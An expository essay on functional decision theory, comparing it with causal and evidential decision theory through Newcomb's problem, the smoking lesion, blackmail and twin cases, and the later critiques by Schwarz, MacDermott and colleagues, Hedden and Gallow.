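In Pearl's framework, an agent who follows CDT has a set of probabilities P and a causal graph G. If she has observed x, she chooses the act a with the highest value of:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a), observation = x) × U(o)

An agent who follows FDT chooses the act with the highest value of:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of her decision function when the inputs are her probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x. The graph now has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation, but the do-operator works as before.

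The equations differ in which variable the agent sets and in how they use her observations. Under CDT, she sets a physical fact about what her body does, while under FDT, she sets a logical fact about what her function returns. Under CDT, she also conditions on what she has seen, which removes every possibility in which she would have seen something else. FDT keeps those possibilities and uses her observation to determine which variable she sets. If she sees a full box, she sets her function's output for the input "full", and if she sees an empty one, she sets its output for "empty".

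The variable FDT(P, G, x) may look circular because its name refers to the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent needs only a variable for the output, not advance knowledge of its value. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

They would have preferred an operator called "true" to the do-operator. The "true" operator would take any statement of logic or mathematics and describe the world in which it held, so one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They did not know how to define it, so they gave the agent a graph and reused Pearl's do-operator. Some of FDT's supporters hope instead for an evidential version, in which the agent conditions on her function's output. That would require conditional probabilities given a logical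 falsehood, which nobody has defined satisfactorily.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy rather than the output for a single observation. They use the simpler equation because, as far as they can tell, the two versions differ only in some problems with several agents. Dai's example of the two copies shows why choosing a policy can help.

By the first section's definitions, FDT collapses into CDT in form, and its originators, Yudkowsky and Soares, nearly concede this. *New paper*, the announcement of FDT by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked, describes it as a modification of CDT that relies on a wider class of dependencies. The next section considers the charge that FDT is merely CDT renamed. Whether FDT also collapses in verdict depends on what its equation recommends.

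### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT uses a graph like Yudkowsky's graph for Andy, with arrows from the output of her decision function to both her act and the prediction. Setting the output therefore affects both. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 if she sets the output to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes". The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box. The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

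EDT gives the same figures, but an FDT agent reaches them differently. Under EDT, an agent's answer can depend on what she expects to do. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she gives one-boxing a probability of zero and can't condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares have her disregard acts with probability zero, so she takes both boxes. An agent who follows FDT can set the output to "one box" however sure she is that it will be something else.

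An agent who follows FDT can work out that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. One objection is that she should then take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to consider taking both, she has to imagine her function returning "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it. They compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, where one should also expect other facts about elliptic curves to be different. When she imagines a different output from the function that the predictor modelled, she lets the prediction change too, but she doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

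Causal decision theorists also argue from dominance that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument varies the act while holding fixed everything the act does not cause, so it restates CDT's method and gives no independent support for it. Every way of constructing hypothetical situations has its own notion of dominance. FDT's version holds fixed that the predictor is almost always right, so an agent who switches from one box to two ends up poorer.

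Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the dominance argument and CDT's equation depend on the same assumption. But FDT's notion of dominance likewise depends on FDT's assumption, so neither notion can settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and prefer to compare how much the followers of each theory earn. The question is then again whether two-boxers choose badly or, as Schwarz says, simply have worse options.

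### Seeing the full box

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the thousand behind. The predictor is again right 99% of the time, and the agent sees two full boxes.

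Under both CDT and EDT, the agent conditions on what she sees. When she sees that box B is full, she compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. Under FDT, she sets her function's output for the input "full" and does not condition on having received that input. The graph therefore includes worlds in which the predictor left box B empty and her act depends on her output for "empty". Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes when she sees that box B is empty.

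If her output for "full" is to take one box, there are two possibilities:

- The predictor is right, with a probability of 0.99. Box B is full, and the agent takes it and gets $1,000,000.
- The predictor is wrong, with a probability of 0.01. Box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes, which is worth q × $1,000.

If her output for "full" is to take both boxes, the possibilities are:

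- The predictor is right, with a probability of 0.99. Box B is empty, and the agent's choice is worth q × $1,000.
- The predictor is wrong, with a probability of 0.01. Box B is full, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

The expected payoffs are therefore:

- one box on seeing "full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- both boxes on seeing "full": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

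An agent who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the thousand, so q should be 1, which gives totals of $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is at least $979,010 better for any value of q, so she leaves the thousand even when she can see the million. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint $10,010 as "$110,00".)

The result depends on whether she conditions on her observation. At this step, Yudkowsky and Soares write an expression that includes the observation "full", but their equation for FDT does not include it and their arithmetic ignores it. If she conditioned on seeing a full box after setting her output, she would exclude the worlds with an empty box. She would then get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, as under CDT. Setting a function's output instead of an act is therefore not enough to make her take one box here, because she must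 also refuse to condition on what she sees.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with a case from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, she gains nothing by paying. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would therefore not pay, and the driver usually detects this and leaves her in the desert. An agent who follows FDT pays and is usually rescued. The case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, with the rescue in place of the million. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people answer differently because the problems are framed differently, and they put little trust in intuitions that depend on framing.

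They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because a person who values keeping her word has a reason to pay the driver that doesn't apply to leaving $1,000 in a box. Under CDT, that reason can count as part of what she wants.

Their other arguments concern what an agent would do in advance. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would commit herself to one-boxing if she knew the problem was coming. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold, since the transparent problem is worth far less to her than the opaque one. An FDT agent needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold. But as with the implant, this does not settle what an agent should do if she is still free to choose.

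FDT's treatment of observations also separates it from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows TDT keeps her $100, but one who follows FDT pays, as under Dai's rule, because FDT's equation still gives tails a probability of 0.5 after she has seen heads. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an earlier announcement with the same short title, calls conditioning on observations a mistake in TDT and presents FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless theory.

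### Why FDT permits smoking

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who follows FDT does not know whether she has a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and would pay $1 to avoid it if she doesn't. Since preferences are an input to the decision function, there are two outputs to consider, one for each set of preferences. Like the gene in Yudkowsky's gum example, the lesion determines which output controls her act but does not change either output. Neither output affects the lesion or the cancer.

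Now take the output for an agent who enjoys smoking. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and let r be the probability that the output for the other preferences is "smoke". With the lesion, she has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000. Without it, the chance is 99%, worth $990,000. Her expected values are:

- smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + r × $1,000)
- refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + r × $1,000)

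Smoking is better by p × $1,000. The terms for not having the lesion are the same in both lines because, without the lesion, the other output controls what she does. Smoking is better under CDT too, but by the full $1,000, because an agent who follows CDT sets the act directly.

Functional decision theory's single equation recommends both one-boxing and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought nobody could consistently choose. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the function's output to the prediction. The graph for the smoking problem has no arrow from the function's output to the cancer, because the cancer does not involve a model of the agent's reasoning.

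An agent could not detect the difference from statistics about acts and outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares show that, for an agent who follows EDT, renaming the variables turns the probabilities for Newcomb's problem into those for the smoking lesion. To know which graph is right, an agent has to know how the correlation arises, as she does in both of these stories.

### Levinstein and Soares's version

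Soares and Levinstein presented the theory at a philosophy workshop in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), which used material cut from early drafts of the longer paper. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version in *The Journal of Philosophy*. They argue mainly from other problems, including one where Death predicts where the agent will go and another where a blackmailer predicts whether she will pay. Their equation for FDT is essentially the same, but they first state the theory in terms closer to Lewis's.

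In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a dependency hypothesis is a list of conditionals, one for each act, of the form "if my algorithm returned a on this input, state s would obtain". The expected utility of an act is then:

EU(a) = Σ P(MyAlgorithm(t) = a □→ s) × U(a, s)

Here t is the input, which includes the agent's probabilities, her values and her observations, and U(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. Like TDT's formula, this is Gibbard and Harper's formula with a different "if" clause. The workshop version had "FDT" where this one has "MyAlgorithm". The change makes it clearer that the agent is reasoning about her own algorithm, whatever it is, though the paper later considers agents whose algorithm follows FDT. The paper's slogan for the theory is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

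The journal version also has a broader account of prediction. In 2017, Soares and Levinstein held that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent or a similar one. In the revised paper, a predictor may look up the agent's act in a reliable appointment book. If the entry is "Damascus" because the agent's algorithm returns "stay", the entry depends on her algorithm even though the book computes nothing.

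*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives another new example, which shows that a predictor's reliability alone is not enough for FDT to recommend taking one box. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction would be the same whatever her algorithm returned, so FDT sensibly recommends taking both boxes. EDT makes the same recommendation, because an agent who knows her eye colour learns nothing more about the box from her own choice.

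The appointment book and the eye-colour test both predict reliably, but only the book's entry depends on the agent's algorithm. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm. They add that an agent can partly infer this dependence from her conditional probabilities. This can help only if those probabilities already cover the outputs of algorithms, because probabilities for acts and outcomes alone do not distinguish Newcomb's problem from the lesion problem.

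An agent may also be unsure which graph is correct. In the revised paper, she can calculate an act's expected utility on each graph, then average the results, weighted by how probable she thinks each graph is. This averaging makes a large difference when the stakes are as uneven as in Newcomb's problem. Let c be her probability that the prediction depends on her algorithm, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box are independent of what she does. One-boxing then gains her $979,000 with probability c and costs her $1,000 with probability 1 − c, so it is better whenever c is greater than about 0.1%.

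But the same arithmetic applies to smoking. An agent should not smoke if she gives slightly more than 0.1% probability to a graph on which her cancer depends on her algorithm as strongly as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. To smoke, she has to be almost certain that this graph is wrong. CDT has a similar difficulty if the agent is unsure about causes, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats CDT's equation the same way, but there are established methods for investigating causes.

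A case from James Joyce shows how much depends on the graph. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake, so they miss. Most people without the lesion can't bring themselves to shoot, but those who do always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

One might draw an arrow from the lesion to the output of FDT. Levinstein and Soares rule this out because the output is fixed once the inputs are, and no lesion can change the value of a function. They suppose instead that the lesion affects which built-in program the agent has. Some programs tend to shoot automatically and others tend to abstain automatically, each with a probability of y. Otherwise the program does whatever FDT recommends. FDT then controls the act with a probability of 1 − y, whether or not the agent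 has the lesion, and the value of recommending "shoot" is:

(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y)

This is positive unless y is 1, so FDT recommends shooting. But suppose that the output controls only people with the lesion, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's model of smoking. Recommending "shoot" is then worth 0.2 × −30 = −6, and FDT recommends abstaining. Levinstein and Soares accept that the correct answer can depend on how the story is filled in. This is reasonable, but it means that a description complete enough for CDT may not be complete enough for FDT.

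### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT has less secure philosophical foundations than CDT. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory and are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. Their equation works if given an accurate graph, but they provide no method for finding one.

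Levinstein and Soares add that there is still no full theory of similarity between algorithms, which FDT needs when a predictor has only an approximate model of the agent, though they think the right graph is clear in every case they discuss. The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* concluded that a theory of logical impossibility "must be developed" if FDT is to succeed. The revised version also allows for a reformulation of FDT that would not need one.

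Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They appeal again to mathematicians' success in reasoning about unproved conjectures, and add that ordinary people can often tell when someone is predicting them and take that into account. These examples show that useful heuristics exist, but not that there is a fact about what would follow if a known function returned a different value. A later section considers whether anyone can coherently suppose that it did. MIRI compares the task to asking how the world would look if the largest number in the set {1, 2, 3} were something other than 3. It also distinguishes the problem from uncertainty about mathematics, because a method exists for assigning probabilities to unproved conjectures, but it is not clear how to use it to calculate expected utilities for inconsistent scenarios.

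Later work has not removed the gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a version of CDT that selects a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation. In Newcomb's problem the physical and logical graphs are the same, so a version of CDT that selected a rule would take one box, as FDT does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only the logical graph connects the two players' rules. According to the paper, drawing that graph in general would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

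## 2018 to 2024: Whether the theory is causal decision theory with different counterfactuals

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his comments in 2018. He complained that they conflated two ways of evaluating an act. One of them makes FDT a special case of CDT, and the other can't be CDT on any reading of "if the agent did this". His complaint was about clarity, but it also poses a dilemma for anyone who says that FDT is CDT with different counterfactuals.

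### Acts that never happen

According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, much of the paper reads as if the agent should ask what would happen if she performed each act. In Schwarz's example, both boxes are transparent and the one that might have held a million is empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent would get $1,000 that way and nothing if she took only the empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that she should take one box because, if she did, she would get a million. Both sides then agree that the value of an act depends on what would be the case if she performed it. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce all accept this too, so FDT would be a form of broad CDT. (Collins had already argued that the word "causal" suits the formula badly.)

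On this interpretation, FDT depends on the backtracking reading of "if", which Schwarz finds unnatural when the predictor has been wrong before. He adds that the long-run earnings of one-boxers have no bearing on what an English sentence means. A supporter of FDT could avoid the argument about English by stipulating a technical "if", as Gibbard and Harper did, but her theory would still be a special case of broad CDT.

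The other half of the dilemma comes from blackmail. Suppose that an agent has a secret whose exposure would cost her $10,000. A blackmailer who can predict her with 99% accuracy demands $1,000 if and only if he predicts that she would pay. If she refuses, he exposes her. The demand has arrived. FDT nevertheless compares her two possible outputs as follows:

- pay if blackmailed: 0.99 × −$1,000 = −$990
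- refuse if blackmailed: 0.01 × −$10,000 = −$100

So she should refuse. But in the second line, 99% of the probability belongs to worlds where no demand arrives and she doesn't refuse anything. If the blackmailer never made mistakes, all of it would, and FDT would assign refusing a value of zero based only on worlds in which nobody refuses.

Schwarz points out that a conditional about the act cannot work this way, since "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true. In every world where she refuses, she has received a demand and, in this example, loses $10,000. A backtracking reading doesn't help, because it can't change the past in a way that removes the demand she is refusing. It can help in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent can take both boxes whether or not the million is there. Drescher could therefore use a conditional about acts to defend one-boxing in that problem,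 but nobody can defend refusing blackmail in the same way.

This also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt Joyce's representation theorem to FDT. The theorem requires an agent who supposes an act to be certain that she performs it, but an agent who supposes that her function returns "refuse" is almost certain that she never gets the chance to refuse. The theorem also requires her probabilities to remain coherent, which the next section discusses.

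Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop all claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. They should say instead that she evaluates an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, sets out the two theories in this way:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s ‖ the agent does a) × V(a, s)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s ‖ her decision algorithm ranks a highest) × V(a, s)

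The double bar means that the agent images on what follows it, and V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. The two theories use the same method of supposing but apply it to different propositions. The formula states FDT clearly, but V(a, s) is puzzling in blackmail cases. If no demand arrives in s, the agent has nothing to refuse, so V(refuse, s) is undefined. The formula makes sense in these cases only if "refuse" stands for something the agent can have without being blackmailed, such as a policy.

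### Policies as options

A policy of refusing blackmail is in force whether or not anyone makes a demand. If the agent's options are policies, she has the policy she is evaluating even in worlds without a demand. "If she had this policy, she would have this policy" is again trivially true, but this is no longer a problem. Broad CDT can use Gibbard and Harper's formula with "if she had this policy" as the condition, and it gives the same values as FDT, −$990 and −$100. It also satisfies Joyce's requirement of certainty.

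The same method works in the transparent Newcomb problem with its 99% accurate predictor. On a broad reading, the prediction would probably have been different if the agent's policy had been different. Her four possible policies then have these expected payoffs:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
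| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy, and the one FDT recommends, is to leave the thousand when the million is there and take it when the million is missing. Broad CDT therefore matches FDT in this problem if the agent evaluates policies by the probabilities she had before she looked.

She needs both changes. If she chooses among policies but conditions on having seen the million, two-boxing is better, just as it was when she set her function's output and then conditioned. If she instead ignores what she has seen but intervenes on her act, the intervention cuts the link between the act and whatever the predictor knew about her, so two-boxing is again $1,000 better.

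A causal decision theorist can accept policies as options, at least if the agent can choose one before the prediction. She will find it much harder to accept that agents should ignore what they have seen. The founders' formulas use the agent's probabilities at the time of choice, and someone looking at a million dollars does not think the box may be empty. In the blackmail case, Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it, though he admits he cannot prove this from premises that supporters of FDT would accept.

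They reply that an agent who keeps to the best policy does as well as one who committed in advance. But as with Meacham's strategies, CDT recommends abandoning the plan once the agent can see the money. The theory with both changes uses CDT's formula, but applies it to beliefs that a causal decision theorist would say the agent no longer has.

### Mechanised causal graphs

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli separate the contribution of policies from that of similarity. An ordinary causal graph has arrows between variables such as the act, the prediction and the payout. A mechanised graph gives each variable an additional parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is her policy if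 she has only one decision to make.

Their graph for Newcomb's problem, without the mechanism of the payout, is:

- agent's rule → act → payout
- agent's rule → predictor's rule → prediction → payout

The agent's rule does the work of the "disposition" in the first section's graph. The three theories then differ in what the agent does to the graph. Write D for her act, R for her rule, Obs for her observations and U for the payout:

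EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

E is the expected value. Conditioning and intervening on the act work as they did in the first section. Under FDT, the agent instead sets the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

In the transparent problem, the graph has another arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent can see what the predictor did. Once she conditions on the prediction, her act gives her no further evidence about it, so under EDT she now takes both boxes. Under FDT she does not condition on the prediction and still takes one.

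Including the agent's rule in this graph is useful even if one never intervenes on it. If the prediction depended on the act and the act on the prediction, the arrows would form a loop. An agent could also refute any predictor by taking one box if and only if the million was missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid both problems by making the prediction depend on the rule, which covers what the agent would do on seeing a full box. A causal decision theorist can accept this graph as a description of the decision problem.

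The twin prisoner's dilemma requires a further decision about the graph. The two players run on the same source code, which a compiler turns into a policy for each of them. One way to set the agent's rule is to change the physical result of compiling her copy:

- source code → agent's rule → agent's act
- source code → twin's rule → twin's act

Nothing she sets here affects her twin, so she defects. The other way is to suppose that the code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it:

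- agent's rule → agent's act
- agent's rule → twin's rule → twin's act

Her rule now affects her twin's act, and she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal graph. An agent can condition, intervene on a physical graph or intervene on a logical one, and in each case she can either update on her observations or choose a rule without updating. This gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
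|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| EDT without updating | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT without updating | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

(One sentence in the paper says that CDT recommends one box in the transparent version, but its table and its calculation both have two.)

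CDT without updating is narrow CDT with the two changes from the transparent problem. It disagrees with FDT only in the twin case, where not updating has no effect because neither player observes anything before choosing. FDT is therefore more than narrow CDT applied to policies.

The agreement about boxes in the table depends on the arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor's rule being physical, as it might be if the predictor had examined the agent. If the predictor instead ran another copy of the agent's source code, made before the agent's own copy, the physical graph would look like the one for twins. CDT without updating would then recommend taking both boxes, while FDT would still recommend taking one.

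In these three problems, FDT and EDT without updating recommend the same actions. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories differ only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers doubt are well defined. They therefore suggest that EDT without updating could probably replace FDT, with the advantage that it needs no logical graph. If they are right, FDT's recommendations are closer to those of a form of EDT than to those of any form of narrow CDT, even though its formula looks more like CDT's.

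### Adding a node and arrows

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT with logical causation, which suggests a quick argument that FDT is nothing new. For any decision problem, we can draw a causal graph and add a node for the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows to her act, her twin's act, the prediction and anything else that FDT says depends on that output. If we then apply the do-operator to the new node, CDT's method gives FDT's verdict.

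Some accounts of FDT make this relabelling look natural. Kocurek describes the output of the agent's algorithm as in effect a "common cause" of her act and the prediction. *Decision theory*, an essay on Pearl's causal graphs, likewise presents a timeless approach as one of at least three ways to use the graphs to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently.

The relabelling always works, but it shows only that FDT can be written in CDT's form. The same method also works for EDT. In the simplest version of the smoking lesion, one can draw an arrow from smoking to the lesion and attach the agent's conditional probabilities to it. No arrow leads into the act, so intervening on the act removes no arrows and has the same effect as conditioning on it. CDT's formula then gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, as EDT does.

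A graph with a single arrow from the act to the state can represent any beliefs about acts and states, provided that every act has nonzero probability. On that graph, P(state | do(act)) equals P(state | act). MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem this way, with an arrow from the decision to the prediction, and they warn that this arrow is not causal. If adding arrows were enough to make FDT a kind of CDT, EDT would be a kind of CDT too.

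CDT therefore has to include a view about which arrows to draw. In the lesion problem, a causal decision theorist rejects the arrow from smoking to the lesion because smoking does not cause lesions. To decide whether she could accept FDT's graph, she needs a way to tell which arrows are causal.

### What makes an arrow causal

Not all causal decision theorists rule out causes that come after their effects, so the order of events may not settle the matter, even though the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that CDT can deal with an oracle whose knowledge of the future is caused by the future events themselves.

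One of Gallow's cases, which he credits to Roberts, involves two Christmas presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. Santa has put a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other. The agent has a sticker, and the oracle tells her that the present she will put it on contains the toy. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on her own present is a rational way to get the toy, and concludes that doing so would cause Santa to have given it to her. Gallow rejects this conclusion. On his graph, the agent does not influence Santa. They both influence which present has the toy and the sticker, and this influences what the oracle says.

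Roberts infers what causes what from what it is rational to do. A supporter of FDT would make the same inference if she called the link between twins causal because it gives the agent a reason to cooperate. CDT's advice is supposed to follow from the causal facts, so a causal decision theorist needs a way to identify those facts without first assuming what it is rational to do.

Another proposed test relies on causation running in only one direction. If the agent's choice caused her twin's, her twin's choice could not also cause hers. But according to FDT, if either twin cooperated, the other would too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the outputs of the twins' algorithms as "subjunctively interdependent", and Leslie had already said that quasi-causation between doubles is reciprocal. By this test, the link between the twins is not causal, and FDT is a rival to CDT.

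The test separates FDT from a theory that counts only causes, but the two theories' different advice about twins already did that. It does not separate FDT from broad CDT, which never required its conditionals to run in one direction. It also fits FDT's own graph poorly, because the arrows there run from the output of the shared function to each twin's act, and none run back. Similarly, tampering with a calculator's display does not change the sum it was working out. Each twin's act is evidence about the other's because they have the same source, but each act depends on the output in only one direction, as in any causal relation.

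Causation may sometimes run in both directions. In Gallow's graph of the presents, the agent's choice influences the outcome, the outcome influences the oracle, and the oracle's announcement may influence the choice. A causal decision theorist who allows for such loops cannot define causation as running in only one direction.

In the logical graph for twins, the arrow runs from the agent's rule to her twin's, but the twin would draw it the other way. MacDermott and colleagues explain that they draw the graph from one agent's point of view, and they mention that one could instead have each policy cause the other. A graph of the physical causes in two separate rooms should not depend on who draws it. Giving both twins a single node for their shared function removes the difference, but that node then represents a mathematical fact.

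A better test is what would happen in an experiment. According to MacDermott and colleagues, researchers could in principle discover the probabilities that CDT needs by finding people similar to the agent, assigning them acts at random and recording the results. The researchers would have to assign the acts from outside the system, so that no predictor could foresee them. Box B would then be full, and a twin would cooperate, equally often whichever act they assigned. For CDT without updating, they could randomly assign rules instead of acts.

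Nobody can run the corresponding experiment for FDT, because it would require giving the same function different outputs. Rewriting the source code before anyone copied it would change how both twins behave, but they would then be computing a different function, so the experiment would not show what would follow if the original function had another output.

Lewis's account of causal dependence gives the same result for another reason. As Gallow explains, Lewis defined it as a relation between distinct events, and the output of a mathematical function is not an event. A causal decision theorist can therefore reject FDT's graph without being arbitrary, on the grounds that its arrows describe a different relation from the one she cares about. This does not prove that an agent should ignore her function's output.

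### Hedden's theory and Gallow's reply

Academic philosophers have had a similar argument over whether conditionals or causes are what matter in CDT. In 2023, Brian Hedden argued that what he called counterfactual decision theory is different from CDT and better. His theory uses Gibbard and Harper's formula with the standard reading of "if", so unlike FDT, it holds the prediction in Newcomb's problem fixed. He thinks the conditionals in this formula are not really about causes.

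Hedden's first example is a window that you want broken. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, so the idea that you should cause good results seems to favour throwing. Every existing version of CDT recommends not throwing, because the window would break either way and throwing takes effort. Hedden concludes that these versions no longer follow CDT's own guiding idea.

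Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that Hedden has misunderstood CDT's guiding idea. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. If you throw, you cause the window to break and may be to blame for it, but you have no influence over whether it breaks. CDT is about influence, though its founders occasionally wrote as if it were about causing, partly because philosophers had not yet carefully separated the two.

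Hedden also argues that CDT neglects acts that someone values for their own sake, since no act causes itself. Gallow's answer uses a choice between going for a walk and staying at home before a dinner that will end with either cake or jello. Suppose that the agent gives each dessert a probability of one half and that the walk and the cake are each worth 2 to her, with nothing for staying at home or for jello. Lewis's formula then gives:

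- walk: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3
- stay at home: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The walk has no effect on dessert, but its own value still counts, because the formula assigns values to acts and states together.

In the hardest of Hedden's cases, an agent is almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. She must choose between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws together entail that she takes bet A.

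| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bet B | wins $10 | loses $1 |

If she takes bet A, she will almost certainly win $1, and if she takes bet B, she will lose $1. Hedden argues that CDT nevertheless recommends bet B, because she has no control over the laws or the initial state, and bet B pays $9 more whether Q is true or false.

Gallow answers that she cannot take bet B while Q is true, so the $10 prize is impossible and bet B is not better in every case. He also argues that someone can have control over two things together without having control over either one separately. For example, a physicist may have two ways to prepare a pair of photons. With either method, each photon has a 50% chance of passing through a filter. But the chance that both pass is 41% with one method and 9% with the other, so the physicist has some control over whether they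 both pass.

What CDT recommends here depends on what would be different if the agent chose differently. Some philosophers hold that the microscopic details of the distant past would have been different. She would then win $1 with bet A and lose $1 with bet B, so she should take bet A. Others, like Lewis, hold that a small miracle would have occurred. Let x be her probability that she will take bet A. On this view, the expected payoffs are:

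- bet A: x × $1 + (1 − x) × −$10 = $11x − $10
- bet B: −$1

She should then take bet A if x is greater than 9/11 and bet B if x is smaller. Hedden's and Lewis's theories give the same advice whenever "if" is read the same way in both, so Gallow sees no reason to treat them as rivals.

Gallow counts both readings as causal, even though one lets the past depend on the present. The philosophers who accept that reading limit this dependence to microscopic details, so a prediction that someone has already written down would be the same whatever the agent chose. A theory can therefore allow some backtracking without being any more like FDT.

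Counterfactual versions of CDT face another possible collapse, into EDT. Fusco shows in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that an agent's credences in conditionals about her own acts become evidential probabilities once she conditions on the act. In Newcomb's problem, if she takes one box, "if she took one box, box B would be full" is true exactly when box B is full, so her credence in it rises to 0.99 when she learns that she is taking one box. That alone does not make one-boxing the better choice under CDT. On the causal reading, she is now also 99% sure that box B would have been full if she had taken both, so she still expects that two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more.

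Gallow holds that causal conditionals, by definition, keep fixed whatever the agent does not influence. If someone persuaded him that, in this causal sense, the laws of nature would have been different had he acted differently, he would conclude that he influences the laws. By the same reasoning, a supporter of FDT can describe the link between twins in two ways. She can say that an agent influences her twin, in which case FDT is CDT with a surprising view about influence, or that the conditional linking their choices is not causal, in which case FDT is a different theory.

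The agent's own language does not settle which description is right. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that an agent controls the output of her twin's algorithm because it is the same as her own, and contrasts this with CDT, which recognises only physical causes. Gallow agrees that an agent should care only about what she can control, but disagrees with the paper about how far that control extends.

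Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* includes a simple case in which the theories disagree. An agent must choose between a left box and a right box, which contain the same amount. A predictor she knows to be accurate put $100 in each box if he foresaw that she would choose the left one, and $10 in each if he foresaw that she would choose the right one. CDT ranks the two choices equally, since she would get the same amount from either box. EDT recommends the left box. So does FDT if the prediction depends on her decision function, because the output "left" is then worth $100 and "right" $10.

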